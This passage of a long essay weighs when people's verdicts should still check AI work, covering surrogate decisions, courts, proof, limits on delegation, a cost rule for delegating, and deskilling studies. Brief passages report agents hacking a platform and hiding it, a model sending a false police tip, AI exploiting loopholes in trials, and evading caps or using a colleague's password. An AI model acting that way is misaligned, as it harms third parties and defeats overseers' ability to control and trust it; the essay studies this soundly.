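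The reply has less force when the person can't consent. Doctors treating an unconscious patient usually ask relatives what the patient would have wanted. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) pooled earlier studies and found that relatives and other surrogates predicted the patient's wishes correctly 68% of the time. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp and colleagues, 2024) proposes a language model trained on a patient's own writings and records. If such a model clearly beat 68%, doctors would have a good reason to consult it. Some people would still prefer a husband or daughter to decide, even if that meant more mistakes, and they can say so in advance. Doing so would be an exercise of the patient's own authority, so the model's accuracy wouldn't override it.

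People can also delegate small decisions. Someone who lets an AI choose her music or reorder her groceries has consented to its guesses, and she can cancel the arrangement. Her consent depends on her having actually given this standing permission, not on how likely she was to give it.

### Verdicts, votes and public values

A program that correctly predicted every ballot in a country would identify the winner of the election, but it wouldn't have elected anyone. The winner holds office because of the votes people actually cast, and until they vote, they can change their minds or stay at home.

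Many public decisions also involve a question that more data can't answer. An AI might estimate better than any city council how many lives a lower speed limit would save and how many hours drivers would lose. The council would still have to decide how many lost hours one life is worth. Residents have to live with that decision, and they can elect a different council if they dislike it.

In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguishes a game with an official scorer from one in which a goal is whatever the scorer says it is. In the first game, the scorer's ruling is final, but the scorer is still trying to apply the rules and can get them wrong. Courts are like this scorer, because they have the authority to decide a case but can still decide it incorrectly.

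Several laws protect the role of a human decision-maker. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (2016) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly serious effects on them. The exceptions are contracts, explicit consent and cases authorised by law, but a company that relies on either of the first two must still let people ask for a human to intervene. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice applied the article to SCHUFA, a German company that supplied credit scores to banks, which then made the decisions. The court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. This means the article can still apply when a bank employee makes the final decision, if the employee always follows the score.

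The rules for courts are similar. Under the preamble to the EU's AI Act, AI tools may support judges, but the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let a sentencing judge consider a score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending, but not use it to determine whether to send someone to prison or for how long. This limit is hard to enforce because only the judge could know how much the score mattered, and the judge may not know either.

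Legitimacy is an imperfect reason to leave a verdict to people, because those with authority may badly misread the evidence. In 1999 an English jury convicted Sally Clark of murdering her two baby sons. A paediatrician had testified that the chance of two natural cot deaths in a family like hers was one in 73 million. He got this figure by squaring the chance of one such death, one in 8,543. Squaring is correct only if the deaths are independent, but brothers share genes and a home. Even a correct figure would not have been the chance that Clark was innocent, because double murders of babies are also extremely rare. If two natural deaths struck one family in a million and two murders one in ten million, two dead babies in a family would be ten times as likely to have died naturally as to have been murdered. The Court of Appeal upheld the conviction in 2000 and quashed it in 2003, after it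 emerged that a pathologist had not disclosed test results.

Any current frontier model could point out the mistake in the statistics, but that doesn't mean the model should have delivered the verdict. A court could leave the technical question to whoever answers it most accurately, provided both sides can challenge the answer, and still decide for itself what counts as reasonable doubt and what punishment is just. This division works well unless the technical answer settles the case, as DNA evidence sometimes does already. The court's verdict is then close to a formality.

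Insisting on human judges for the sake of legitimacy can also harm innocent people. If human courts convicted 4% of 10,000 innocent defendants and an AI court only 2%, keeping human courts would send 200 more innocent people to prison. A society might reasonably decide that this is too many and hand cases to AI courts, perhaps starting with parking fines. But it would have to make that decision itself, perhaps through an act of parliament, because a benchmark result can't transfer the power to punish from a court to a machine.

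### Facts that only the person on the spot has

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that much useful knowledge is about the particular circumstances of time and place, and that no central planner ever has all of it. Like the planner, an AI system trained on every medical journal can still lack the information that one old man in a care home always says he's fine, and grips the arm of his chair when he isn't. If the system proposes reducing his painkillers because he reports no pain, his carer is right to object, although she knows far less medicine.

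The comparison between physicians and MAI-DxO leaves out the advantage a doctor has from knowing a patient for 20 years. In the simulated cases, doctors and the AI could get information only by asking for it.

Private knowledge is probably the least durable of the five grounds. The carer can write down what she knows about the chair, and the system will then have that information too. A company can give its agent access to every calendar and message, and the agent may then have the finance team's deadline when the manager has forgotten it. But some knowledge is hard to put into words, and people withhold some of it on purpose. A manager who knows in confidence that a colleague is about to resign should perhaps not enter this into the planning software. In that case the human advantage lasts as long as people want to protect the colleague's privacy.

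What people take for local knowledge can also be prejudice. A nurse who is sure that a certain patient exaggerates may ignore the first signs of a heart attack. An organisation can find out how far to trust objections based on local knowledge by asking people to state the fact they think the AI is missing whenever they overrule it, then checking how often that fact was true and changed the right answer. If a carer's objections prove right in 30 cases out of 40, the system should defer to her more, but if they prove right in only 5, her colleagues have reason to trust her judgement less.

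### Results that anyone can see

When an AI explains how to fix a dripping tap, the owner can judge the advice by whether the dripping stops. This requires no knowledge of plumbing, and the owner's judgement would be no less reliable if the AI were far better at plumbing. The same is true of much of ordinary life, including recipes, directions and most of what people ask their phones.

Reliable human judgment requires more than a visible result. Colds usually clear up within two weeks, so nearly every cold remedy will seem to work until someone runs a controlled trial. The visible result also has to include most of what matters. A repair that stops a drip may damage the pipe inside the wall, and the owner won't notice until the ceiling below collapses.

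In a version of his lecture that he gave in Los Angeles on October 16, 2026, Tao named power grids, air traffic control, drug research and chip design as areas where this kind of gap worries him, according to 凤凰网's *陶哲轩警告：人类把思考交给AI，危险可能很快到来* (2026), a Chinese news report. An AI's solution might be flawless within the mathematical model and still fail to meet the real need, or even exploit a hole in the model. For example, a plan for a power grid could cut costs on every ordinary day but collapse in the kind of cold spell that comes once in 20 years. Until then, engineers would see savings every month and grow more confident in the plan.

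People can judge visible results, but they aren't always needed to, since a moisture sensor can also detect a drip. Visible results also give AI developers an excellent training signal. Training on them should remove the mistakes that anyone could catch and leave those in the parts of the result that nobody sees. Bowkis and colleagues expect a similar effect from training on human approval.

### When the aim is for people to understand

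An answer sometimes fails its purpose if no person understands it. William Thurston, a leading geometer, made the classic case for this view in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994). He held that mathematicians succeed if their work helps people to "understand and think more clearly and effectively about mathematics". In 1976 two mathematicians had used a massive computer calculation to prove that four colours are enough for any map. Thurston thought that most of those who complained about this proof believed the theorem but were unhappy because they still didn't know why it was true. He compared them to people who use their first computer to print the first 10,000 prime numbers and then realise that they never wanted a list.

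Proof used to be a good sign of understanding, because hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without learning a lot. Sanderson (2026) reports in *If math is more than proof* that many mathematicians feel AI has weakened this link, and proposes giving academic credit for good explanations of results as well as for new proofs. The link has clearly broken in some cases. Landymore (2026) reports in *Mathematicians Can't Make Sense...* that OpenAI's agents solved the Navier-Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for fluid flow, and that in late September mathematicians were still trying to understand the nearly incomprehensible solution.

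Tao built his lecture on this problem. In a post also called *Math 2.0* (2026), he says that he gave it at Caltech on October 9 and that he hopes for a future in which AI sustains human understanding and the role that understanding plays in applying mathematics safely. *陶哲轩：数学2.0时代已至* (文婷, 2026) describes the thought experiment that attracted the most attention. Someone asks an advanced AI for a cancer treatment that will pass a phase 3 trial, the large final test before approval. The AI produces a mixture of unknown chemicals. A mathematical model predicts that the mixture will kill the cancer cells, Lean confirms the mathematics, and the mixture passes the trial. Nobody knows how the AI found it, or whether it is a cure or exploits a loophole in the trial. Before receiving it, a patient might reasonably want at least one cancer expert to understand how it works, or one mathematician to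 understand the model.

In *Verification Is Not Knowledge*, Hullman (2026) recounts critics' reply that a patient with stage 4 cancer would gladly take the new treatment. They have a point. Suppose such a patient has a 10% chance of surviving for five years on existing treatments, and the trial shows 50% for the new one. Even if there is a one-in-five chance that the AI exploited a flaw and the true figure is only 5%, her overall chance with the new treatment is 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 5% = 41%, so she should take it.

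The same 20% chance that the trial is flawed matters more for a drug that healthy people take to prevent cancer. Such a drug might prevent five cases per 1,000 people if the trial is sound, but cause 30 equally serious illnesses if the trial is flawed. On average, it would prevent 0.8 × 5 = 4 cases and cause 0.2 × 30 = 6 illnesses. It would then be worth paying a lot for someone who could tell whether the drug works or only exploits a flaw in the trial. Trials misled doctors before AI was involved. In the 1980s, doctors gave heart-attack patients drugs that reliably suppressed irregular heartbeats, until a trial that counted deaths showed that two of the drugs were killing people.

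Aspirin is only a partial precedent for the mystery treatment. Doctors recommended it for some 70 years before anyone knew how it worked, but nobody had picked it out of billions of candidates because it would pass a trial. Tao's AI does search that way, which favours treatments that exploit loopholes in the trial as well as treatments that work.

Hullman replies that the critics treat understanding as a pleasant state of mind, and that its defenders lose the argument once they accept this. She is more concerned with what happens when something goes wrong. She argues that someone has to be accountable for a scientific claim, meaning that they answer for it, can describe what it rests on, and can respond to challenges. If patients on the new treatment started falling ill in the third year, doctors would urgently need someone who could work out why and which patients to take off it first.

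This is a strong argument for keeping people who understand, but much of it is about accuracy. An AI might one day describe what a claim rests on, answer challenges and trace the illnesses to their cause better than any scientist. But those abilities wouldn't make it answerable, in the sense that patients could sue it and a medical board could strike it off. The cancer example therefore supports human understanding mostly as a way to catch errors, since the patient's aim is to live.

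The human verdict may still decide in pure mathematics, although mathematicians disagree. *Mathematical Illustration* (2026) points out that Thurston was also defending his own work, because Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had used it as an example of mathematics that relied too much on intuition. In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn complained that he had steered the discussion away from reliability and the purpose of proof in the written record. Hanna and Larvor, in *As Thurston Says*, contrast his essay with the views of equally distinguished mathematicians who work with computers. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026), Hales instead values above all the consistency of mathematics and its reliability in support of science.

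In 1998 Thomas Hales announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid used to stack oranges. The proof relied on long computer calculations. After years of work, a panel of referees reported that they were 99% certain it was right but couldn't check everything. Hales and a large team then wrote a formal proof, which a computer finished checking in 2014. If the purpose of mathematics is to produce reliable results, human judgment was by then no longer the deciding test of this proof.

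Cohn (2026), in *The technical debt of AI-generated mathematics*, argues against separating the two aims. People who lack understanding tend to ask for the wrong thing, so even a correct answer often doesn't help them. He regards an impenetrable solution as "barely progress at all". His example is Shinichi Mochizuki's claimed proof of the abc conjecture, a problem about adding whole numbers. Even if the proof is valid, it has had little influence because other mathematicians haven't been able to follow it. Cohn's argument describes well how mathematics has worked among people, but it is less clear that it will hold for AI systems that can build on each other's impenetrable results, and then answer an engineer's question after helping her ask a better one.

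When the aim is for a person to understand something, that person may not be the best judge of whether they do. Rozenblit and Keil (2002), in *The misunderstood limits of folk science*, asked people how well they understood everyday things such as zips and flush toilets. People rated their understanding lower after trying to write out a full explanation. Tao's standard for a proof is stricter than a feeling of insight. He wants to know "whether someone can give a talk about it and take questions", according to The Stanford Daily's *‘Like space aliens landing’*. An AI could ask those questions, and it might expose gaps that a friendly audience would miss. So although a person must do the understanding, confirming it may not require a human examiner.

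In *We’re gonna need a lot more mathematicians*, Sahai (2026) writes that AI systems are already producing beautiful new ideas and that all mathematicians will soon learn how it feels to be unable to keep up. If even the best explanations became too hard for anyone to understand, people would have to choose which parts of mathematics they most wanted to understand. An AI could advise them, but the choice would depend on what they were curious about.

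### Which verdicts survive

In most domains, people's verdicts still count for several reasons, so better AI usually takes over some verdicts and leaves the rest to people. In research, for instance, AI may take over predicting which proposals will succeed, a question on which the TASTE researchers barely agreed. People may still decide which diseases a public fund should try to cure.

| Domain | What people can still judge | Ground | What would end it |
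|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | Whether the record leaves out something about the patient | Private knowledge | The AI gets the same facts |
| Proof | Whether the formal statement means what they intended; whether the proof teaches them anything | Accuracy; understanding as the aim | AI matches intentions to statements more reliably; people can no longer follow, or stop wanting to |
| Software | Whether it does what they wanted today, but not whether it is secure | Visible results; the person as the standard | Important faults stay hidden during normal use |
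| Choice of research | Which problems matter most to the public | Legitimacy | The public hands over the choice |
| Art | Whether they enjoy it, including what they feel about its origin | The person as the standard | Nothing, though deception about the origin makes the verdict unreliable |
| Sentencing | What punishment is just, but not how likely someone is to reoffend | Legitimacy | A change in the law, or judges who always follow the score |
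| Personal care | Whether they are comfortable, and who may touch them | The person as the standard | Loss of the ability to feel or decide, and then only for that person |
| Public spending | How much of one good to give up for another | Legitimacy | Voters give up the power, or lose it through manipulation |

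## Limiting AI to work that people can check

An insurer might let an AI system settle claims for cracked windscreens, because its staff can compare each payment with a photograph and the garage's bill, but leave disputed injury claims to people. An organisation could delegate a type of work to AI only if tests have shown that its evaluators catch enough of the errors. It would leave other work to people, or add checks until the evaluation is good enough. This decision covers thousands of tasks before the AI starts any of them, whereas an approval step covers one action at a time. Gaube and colleagues leave open what to do where effective human oversight is impossible, and limiting delegation in this way is one answer.

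### What to limit

An AI system can be limited by subject, so that it works in only one field, such as tax law. This suits human evaluators, who also specialise, but most fields contain some work that is easy to check and some that isn't. A tax adviser can quickly check the arithmetic on a return, but may wait years to learn whether a court accepts a new way of avoiding tax.

A limit on autonomy restricts how much an AI system may do before a person checks its work. A company might allow an agent to draft emails but not send them, or require it to stop for review after making ten changes to a program.

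People can limit the damage from an AI's errors by restricting what it can do. A shop might let its AI give refunds of up to $50, and a bank might let an agent change only a copy of its database. The bank's limit helps even if reviewers miss an error at first, as long as somebody notices it before the copy replaces the original.

An organisation can also limit the conditions in which an AI is used. Makers of self-driving cars specify an "operational design domain", the conditions in which a car may drive itself. For example, it might be allowed to do so only on mapped motorways, in daylight and dry weather, at less than 60 km/h. Outside those conditions, a person has to drive or the car has to stop. A law firm could similarly let an AI review only contracts that are in English, under 20 pages long and based on the firm's own template. Software can test all three conditions, but could not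 easily test whether a contract is "routine".

### When delegation pays

Suppose an organisation gains 1 unit from each task it delegates to AI, 2% of tasks contain an error, and each undetected error causes a loss of 200 units. If reviewers catch half of the errors, the expected loss per task is 0.02 × 0.5 × 200 = 2 units. This is more than the gain, so the organisation should not delegate. If reviewers catch 80%, the expected loss is 0.02 × 0.2 × 200 = 0.8 units, and delegation yields a net gain of 0.2 units per task.

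In general, delegation pays if

g > p(1 − D)L,

where g is the gain per task, p the share of tasks with an error, D the share of errors that reviewers catch and L the cost of an undetected error. The break-even detection rate is 1 − g/(pL), which is 75% here.

The decision therefore depends on whether reviewers catch more than 75% of the errors, so somebody has to measure their catch rate. Suppose a manager plants 50 known errors and the reviewers catch 40, or 80%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 67% to 89%, so the true rate could easily be below 75%. For the whole interval to be above 75%, the manager would need to plant about 300 errors and the reviewers would still have to catch 80% of them. Even then, the AI's own errors may be harder to spot than the planted ones.

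The rule leaves out the costs of checking and of false alarms. Reviewers who catch more errors only by being stricter also stop more sound outputs, so they may not make delegation worthwhile. If each check costs 0.1 and reviewers wrongly stop 5% of sound outputs at a cost of 2 each, these costs total about 0.198 per task, nearly all of the 0.2 gained at 80% detection.

Gan and Gan want organisations to measure detection for a specified error, and the rule shows why. Suppose 1% of tasks contain an arithmetic slip, which costs 20, and another 1% omit a clause, which costs 380. Reviewers catch 95% of the slips and 65% of the omissions. Overall, they still catch 80% of errors, and the average error still costs 200. But the expected loss is now 0.01 × 0.05 × 20 + 0.01 × 0.35 × 380 ≈ 1.34, so the organisation should not delegate.

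A more accurate AI can fail the rule where an earlier version passed. If the error rate falls to 1% but the remaining errors are so subtle that reviewers catch only 30% of them, the expected loss rises from 0.8 to 1.4. Once the error rate is below 0.5%, delegation is worthwhile even if reviewers don't catch any errors. But an organisation can rely on this threshold only if someone has measured the error rate, which is impossible for work that nobody can evaluate.

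If an undetected error causes a loss of a million units, reviewers have to catch 99.995% of errors, and no realistic test would be enough to confirm that they do. Limiting the damage may be far easier. If the organisation can keep the loss from any error down to 80 units, the expected loss at 50% detection is 0.8 units, and it can delegate without improving its reviewers.

### Doing the work and judging it

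Measuring detection for every class of work would take a lot of effort, so managers may prefer a simpler division in which AI does the work and people judge it. *Execution and Evaluation* (Gan, 2026) measured how much of each job is doing and how much is judging. A language model scored all 19,265 task statements in O\*NET, a US database of what people do in each occupation. Scores ran from 0 to 100, with low scores for evaluation, such as auditing or diagnosing, and high scores for execution, such as writing or building. Gan classed scores of 35 or below as evaluation, 65 or above as execution, and the rest as mixed. The average score was 68 across all occupations and 62 across white-collar ones.

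Four people also scored 200 of the statements, chosen at random. Two people's scores for the same statement differed by 24 points on average, so the classification of any single task is rough. The model's scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of the four people's scores, and predicted the average of any three people's scores better than the fourth person's scores did.

But Gan's score measures what a worker does, not whether anyone can check the result. Writing a computer program and writing a 20-year plan for a city's water supply both count as execution, but only the program can be tested this week. People also shouldn't necessarily keep all the evaluation. According to the same kind of AI scoring, white-collar occupations with more evaluation, such as underwriters and credit analysts, tended to have more tasks that a frontier model could do to a professional standard. Reserving evaluation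 for people would keep them in some jobs where AI may already be the better judge.

When AI makes work cheap to produce, there is also more of it to check. In Gan's model, the share of outputs that gets checked is

m + (1 − m) × V/(κG),

up to a maximum of 1. Here m is the share of checking that software can do, G the number of outputs, κ the human effort needed per output and V the human effort available. If software can do 20% of the checking and people have time for half of the rest, the share is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 60%. If output doubles, it falls to 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. With checks that catch 80% of errors, overall detection falls from 48% to 32%. To reach the 75% in the example above, the organisation would have to check about 94% of outputs, so any permission to delegate should include a cap on volume.

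An organisation can also maintain the number of checks while each becomes less thorough. Gan reports that the ICLR conference has kept to about four reviews per paper since 2021 despite rising submissions, but that reviews have become shorter and reviewers less confident since 2022. Shorter reviews can still be good, so this is only weak evidence that the checking got worse.

### A protocol for deciding what to automate

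In *When Not to Automate*, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) propose a formal procedure for deciding which roles to give to AI. They work at the Santander AI Lab, part of a Spanish banking group, and designed the procedure for financial services. An analyst first fills in 40 fields about a role, such as its cost per case with and without AI, the experience it requires, whether a manual backup exists and whether customers expect a person. Fixed formulas turn 29 of these fields into a cost saving and four risk scores between 0 and 1. The role then goes through the following steps in order and stops at the first one it fails.

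| Step | The role passes if | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | AI saves at least 15% | Preserve: a person keeps the role |
| Loss of knowledge that is hard to write down | Risk is below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Loss of resilience when systems fail | Risk is below 0.70 | Preserve |
| Exposure to regulation | Risk is below 0.70 | Hybrid: AI does the work and a person supervises |
| Loss of trust | Risk is below 0.70 | Augment: AI assists and a person decides |
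| All four risks together | Weighted average is below 0.60 | Hybrid |

The organisation automates a role that passes every step, and reconsiders the decision each quarter. The last step is for roles with several moderate risks. If all four of a role's scores are 0.65, the role passes on each score separately but fails on the average.

The knowledge score, for example, is

0.4 × (1 − c) + 0.3 × r + 0.3 × s,

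where c is how far written rules can capture the job, r how hard it would be to rebuild the lost skill, and s how serious errors are and how much other work depends on the role. Senior architects who approve major design decisions score 0.80, because most of their cases are exceptions and the job takes ten years of experience. They keep the role. Invoice entry scores no more than 0.23 on any risk, so AI takes it over. People also keep incident triage, the first response when a company's systems break, because it has no manual backup. Managers' coaches keep their jobs but get help from AI.

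None of the protocol's 40 fields records how often the AI is wrong or how many of its errors a reviewer would catch, although the delegation rule depends on both. If a role is fully documented and quickly learned, its knowledge score is at most 0.3, even if its errors are critical. The hybrid outcome also assumes that the supervisor is able to check the AI's work. One part of the resilience score seems to work backwards, because a role's risk score is about 0.17 lower if the person in it detects new kinds of threat, which makes automation more likely. That difference could lower a role's score from 0.82, the score for incident triage, to 0.65, which would pass.

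A separate warning for whole processes appears when automated steps take up at least 80% of the working time, unless a regulation requires human involvement at one of the remaining steps. In one example, the warning appears when a bank automates all five equally long steps of granting a loan. If the law requires a person to supervise one of the steps, the automated share falls to exactly 80% and the warning disappears, whether or not that person ever catches an error. Green's criticism of laws that rely on human oversight applies here too.

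Rodríguez Arias and colleagues are comparing the protocol with past automation decisions but have no results yet. The four roles are invented profiles. They showed that the outcomes stay the same if the deciding threshold rises by up to 14%, so the decisions are fairly stable, but this doesn't show that they are right. They haven't measured whether two analysts would fill in the fields the same way. They accept that a firm could adjust the weights to get the decision it already wanted, so they require someone to sign off every change.

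### Building the limits into the AI

Some proposals would build limits into AI systems themselves. In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler argued that advanced AI could consist of many services, each for a bounded task, instead of one general agent. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2025) would rule out systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence, but allow powerful tools that lack at least one of these.

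Microsoft has proposed something similar. In November 2025, Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, announced a team to develop "humanist superintelligence". *Microsoft AI says it'll make superintelligent AI that won't be terrible* (Roth, 2025) quotes him as wanting it to be "carefully calibrated, contextualized, within limits" and without "high degrees of autonomy". The models Microsoft has released since then vary in how limited they are. TechRadar's *We need an AI that places humanity first* lists models for images, voice, transcription and coding, along with the company's first reasoning model. A transcription model does one job, which anyone who can hear the recording can check, while a reasoning model has no comparable limit.

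On September 14, 2026, Microsoft published a 37-page draft code of conduct meant to guide the development of its own models from 2027 (Revell, 2026, *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount*). The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task (THE Journal, 2026, *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control*). Models must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must treat any violation of the code as a failure (BNN Bloomberg, 2026, *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control*). For example, an agent that can't finish the payroll because it lacks access to a file should report the problem rather than use a colleague's password.

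Such a code could make other limits more reliable, for example by stopping an agent from splitting a $500 refund into ten parts to get around a $50 cap. But the code doesn't determine which work people can check, and training on it may remove only the violations that evaluators notice. Evaluators are likely to miss violations that agents try to hide, as in the incident Suleyman gave as an example of the danger. In July 2026, BNN Bloomberg reports, about 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and at times tried to hide what they had done.

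### Staying inside the limits

A general model keeps its other abilities when a company assigns it to one subject. The model that reviews a law firm's contracts can probably also write malware, and an instruction to stick to contracts may not hold. Subjects also overlap, so a contract to build a chemical plant may raise questions about chemistry. Limiting what the system can do is more reliable than limiting its subject. If the contract reviewer can only add comments to a document and has no internet access, it can't send a false tip to the police, which Claude Haiku 4.5 has done.

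The work can also change until it no longer resembles what the organisation tested. Suppose a tenth of the tasks are new, and reviewers catch only 30% of the errors in those but still catch 80% in the rest. Overall detection is then 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 30% = 75%, which eliminates the whole benefit of delegation in the example. There may be no visible sign of the problem. Gan and Gan point out that a program can still compile when the software that scans it for faults has failed to analyse it, so the developers can carry on without the check.

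Self-driving cars can more easily recognise when they are reaching the limit of their competence, because they can measure their speed and detect rain. An AI system or its reviewers may not realise that a contract is of a new kind. Gaube and colleagues describe handover, in which a person takes over when the system reaches its limit, as the least demanding form of effective oversight. Even handover requires a person or system to notice the limit in time. An organisation can reduce the risk of missing it by using conditions that software can check, such as length, language and template, and by repeating the detection test on recent work.

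### What holding back costs

A company that limits AI to work people can check may lose business to one that doesn't. Whether the competitor gains depends on who pays for the errors. At 50% detection, a company that bears the full cost of undetected errors loses money by delegating, so it has no commercial reason to copy a reckless rival. But if customers bear three quarters of the cost, the company's expected loss is only 0.5 per task, less than its gain of 1. Making companies liable for the full damage would remove the advantage of passing losses to customers, but liability works poorly for errors that nobody discovers or that cost more than the company owns.

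Competition is harder to restrain among developers of frontier models, because a company that holds back could lose the lead. Suleyman said in December 2025 that Microsoft would stop developing any system that could "run away from us", and called this "a novel position in the industry", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence* (2025). By September 2026 he was urging the labs to coordinate, and Bishop's *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk were calling for slower development. Companies that agree in public may still act differently once a limit loses them customers.

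Limiting AI in this way also means losing some of what it could do. The delegation rule as stated understates this loss because it leaves out the mistakes people make when they do the work instead. If people doing the same work make errors in 3% of tasks and their colleagues catch 70% of them, the expected loss is 0.03 × 0.3 × 200 = 1.8 per task. Delegating to the AI at 50% detection has an expected loss of 2 and a gain of 1, so the net loss is 1. If somebody has to do the work anyway, the AI is the better choice, even though it fails the rule. An organisation should therefore test its present arrangements as strictly as it tests the AI.

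### Outrunning the evaluators in one field

MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft* (2026) reports that Microsoft, in its draft code, expects superintelligent AI to surpass people at most tasks in the next decade. Confining such a system to medicine would not make its work easier for doctors to check. It could still propose a treatment that no doctor can assess, and doctors might even trust it too much because it is specialized.

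Chess engines have outplayed every human for years, and even grandmasters often can't tell why an engine's move is good. The engines are still safe because their effects are limited, and the worst possible result is a lost game. A medical system has no such natural limit, since its advice can kill a patient.

Limiting an AI to one subject is still useful because it helps an organisation decide which specialists to hire, and a system without access to power stations or bank accounts can do less damage. But the organisation also has to separate the tasks within that subject that people can check from those they can't. A hospital could accept a surprising diagnosis if a reliable blood test confirms it, even if its doctors understand little of the AI's reasoning. It would have less reason to let the same system redesign its treatment of a chronic disease, where the harm might take ten years to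 appear.

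## Keeping human evaluators in practice

Limiting AI to work that people can check is a safeguard only while people can still check it. Reviewers who rely on an automated checker every day may slowly lose the ability to work without it, and newcomers may never acquire it. One proposal is to have people keep doing some of the work, or some of the checking, without AI. For example, an accounting firm might have its staff audit one set of books in twenty by hand, even if an AI would do it better. The purpose would be to preserve the firm's verification capacity, meaning people's ability to detect a specified kind of error without the automated checker they normally use.

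### Operators who only watch

Bainbridge (1983) raised this worry in *Ironies of Automation*, long before today's AI. When factories and aircraft were automated, human operators still had to watch the system and take over if it failed. An experienced operator brings a process to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots in both directions. But after a long time spent only watching, the experienced operator may handle the controls like a beginner. Takeovers also tend to come when something has already gone wrong, so the operator needs more skill than usual.

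The ability to diagnose faults also fades, because people recall knowledge easily only if they use it often. They build that knowledge by acting and seeing what happens, so classroom teaching alone is a poor substitute for practice. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated plants of the time depended on operators who had learned their skills on manual ones, and that later generations would not have those skills. Similarly, many of today's code reviewers learned to program before AI could do it for them.

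Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or giving them simulator practice if managers found that idea laughable. Operators might not have minded the manual work, since managers at one automated plant had to be present at night to stop staff from switching the process to manual. The most reliable systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators hardly ever get to practise on real failures.

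### Doctors with and without the AI

The best-known evidence that AI can have this effect comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish centres that had introduced such a system but still carried out some examinations without it. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports the results for the 19 experienced doctors involved. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%) in the three months before the AI arrived, and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) in the three months after, a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

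Lost skill would explain this fall, but so might differences in the patients or the season, because the study only compared two periods. If doctors tended to use the AI on patients who were more likely to have adenomas, there would have been fewer to find in the unaided group. Margondai and colleagues list other researchers' published criticisms, which are that the two groups of patients differed in ways that affect detection, that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking, and that the number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly.

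A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who had used AI. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period of using AI, and counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

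| Doctors | Before the AI | With the AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| 7 less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group did significantly worse after the AI than before it, but this doesn't rule out some loss. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%. The less experienced doctors performed their last set of examinations an average of about 17 months after their first, and what they learned in between could have hidden a loss.

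The two studies also measured different things. The Polish doctors were still using AI for their other patients, while the Norwegians had gone back to working without it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once the AI is gone. That would be less reassuring for a hospital whose system fails suddenly than for one that gives up AI for good, because its doctors, like the Polish doctors, will have been relying on AI until then.

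Pilots may be a better guide to which skills fade. Gan and Gan cite a simulator study in which airline pilots who relied on automation kept their manual control skills better than the cognitive skills needed for manual flight. Evaluating an AI's work depends almost entirely on cognitive skills.

### Learning to program with help

Newcomers raise a separate problem because they don't yet have the skill to lose. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half could ask an assistant based on GPT-4o that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

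The group with the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 and was not significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about debugging, or finding out why code fails, which reviewers of AI-written code have to do. During the tasks, a typical programmer ran into three errors without the assistant and one with it. Shen and Tamkin think the group without the assistant learned by fixing those errors on its own.

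How people used the assistant seems to have mattered a great deal. Four people who had it write all the code averaged 39% on the quiz, and four who kept asking it to fix or check their code averaged 24%. Seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the keenest learners may simply have asked the best questions. The experiment also lasted only about an hour, while professional skill takes years to develop.

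Other experiments have found conflicting average effects. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), people who had access to AI while learning later scored higher when working without it. A learning session without AI improved scores by about one standard deviation, AI access added roughly a quarter of that, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review of this research, describes trials with 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but left people worse at working alone. The harm was concentrated among those who asked for solutions instead of hints. A newcomer can probably learn much more from an AI that explains things than from one that does the work for them.

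### Why a better checker can weaken its users

Gan and Gan model an organisation whose reviewers look for errors with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. They measure each source of evidence by what it adds to d′², the square of the sensitivity index, because independent sources then simply add up:

d′² = b + K + G.

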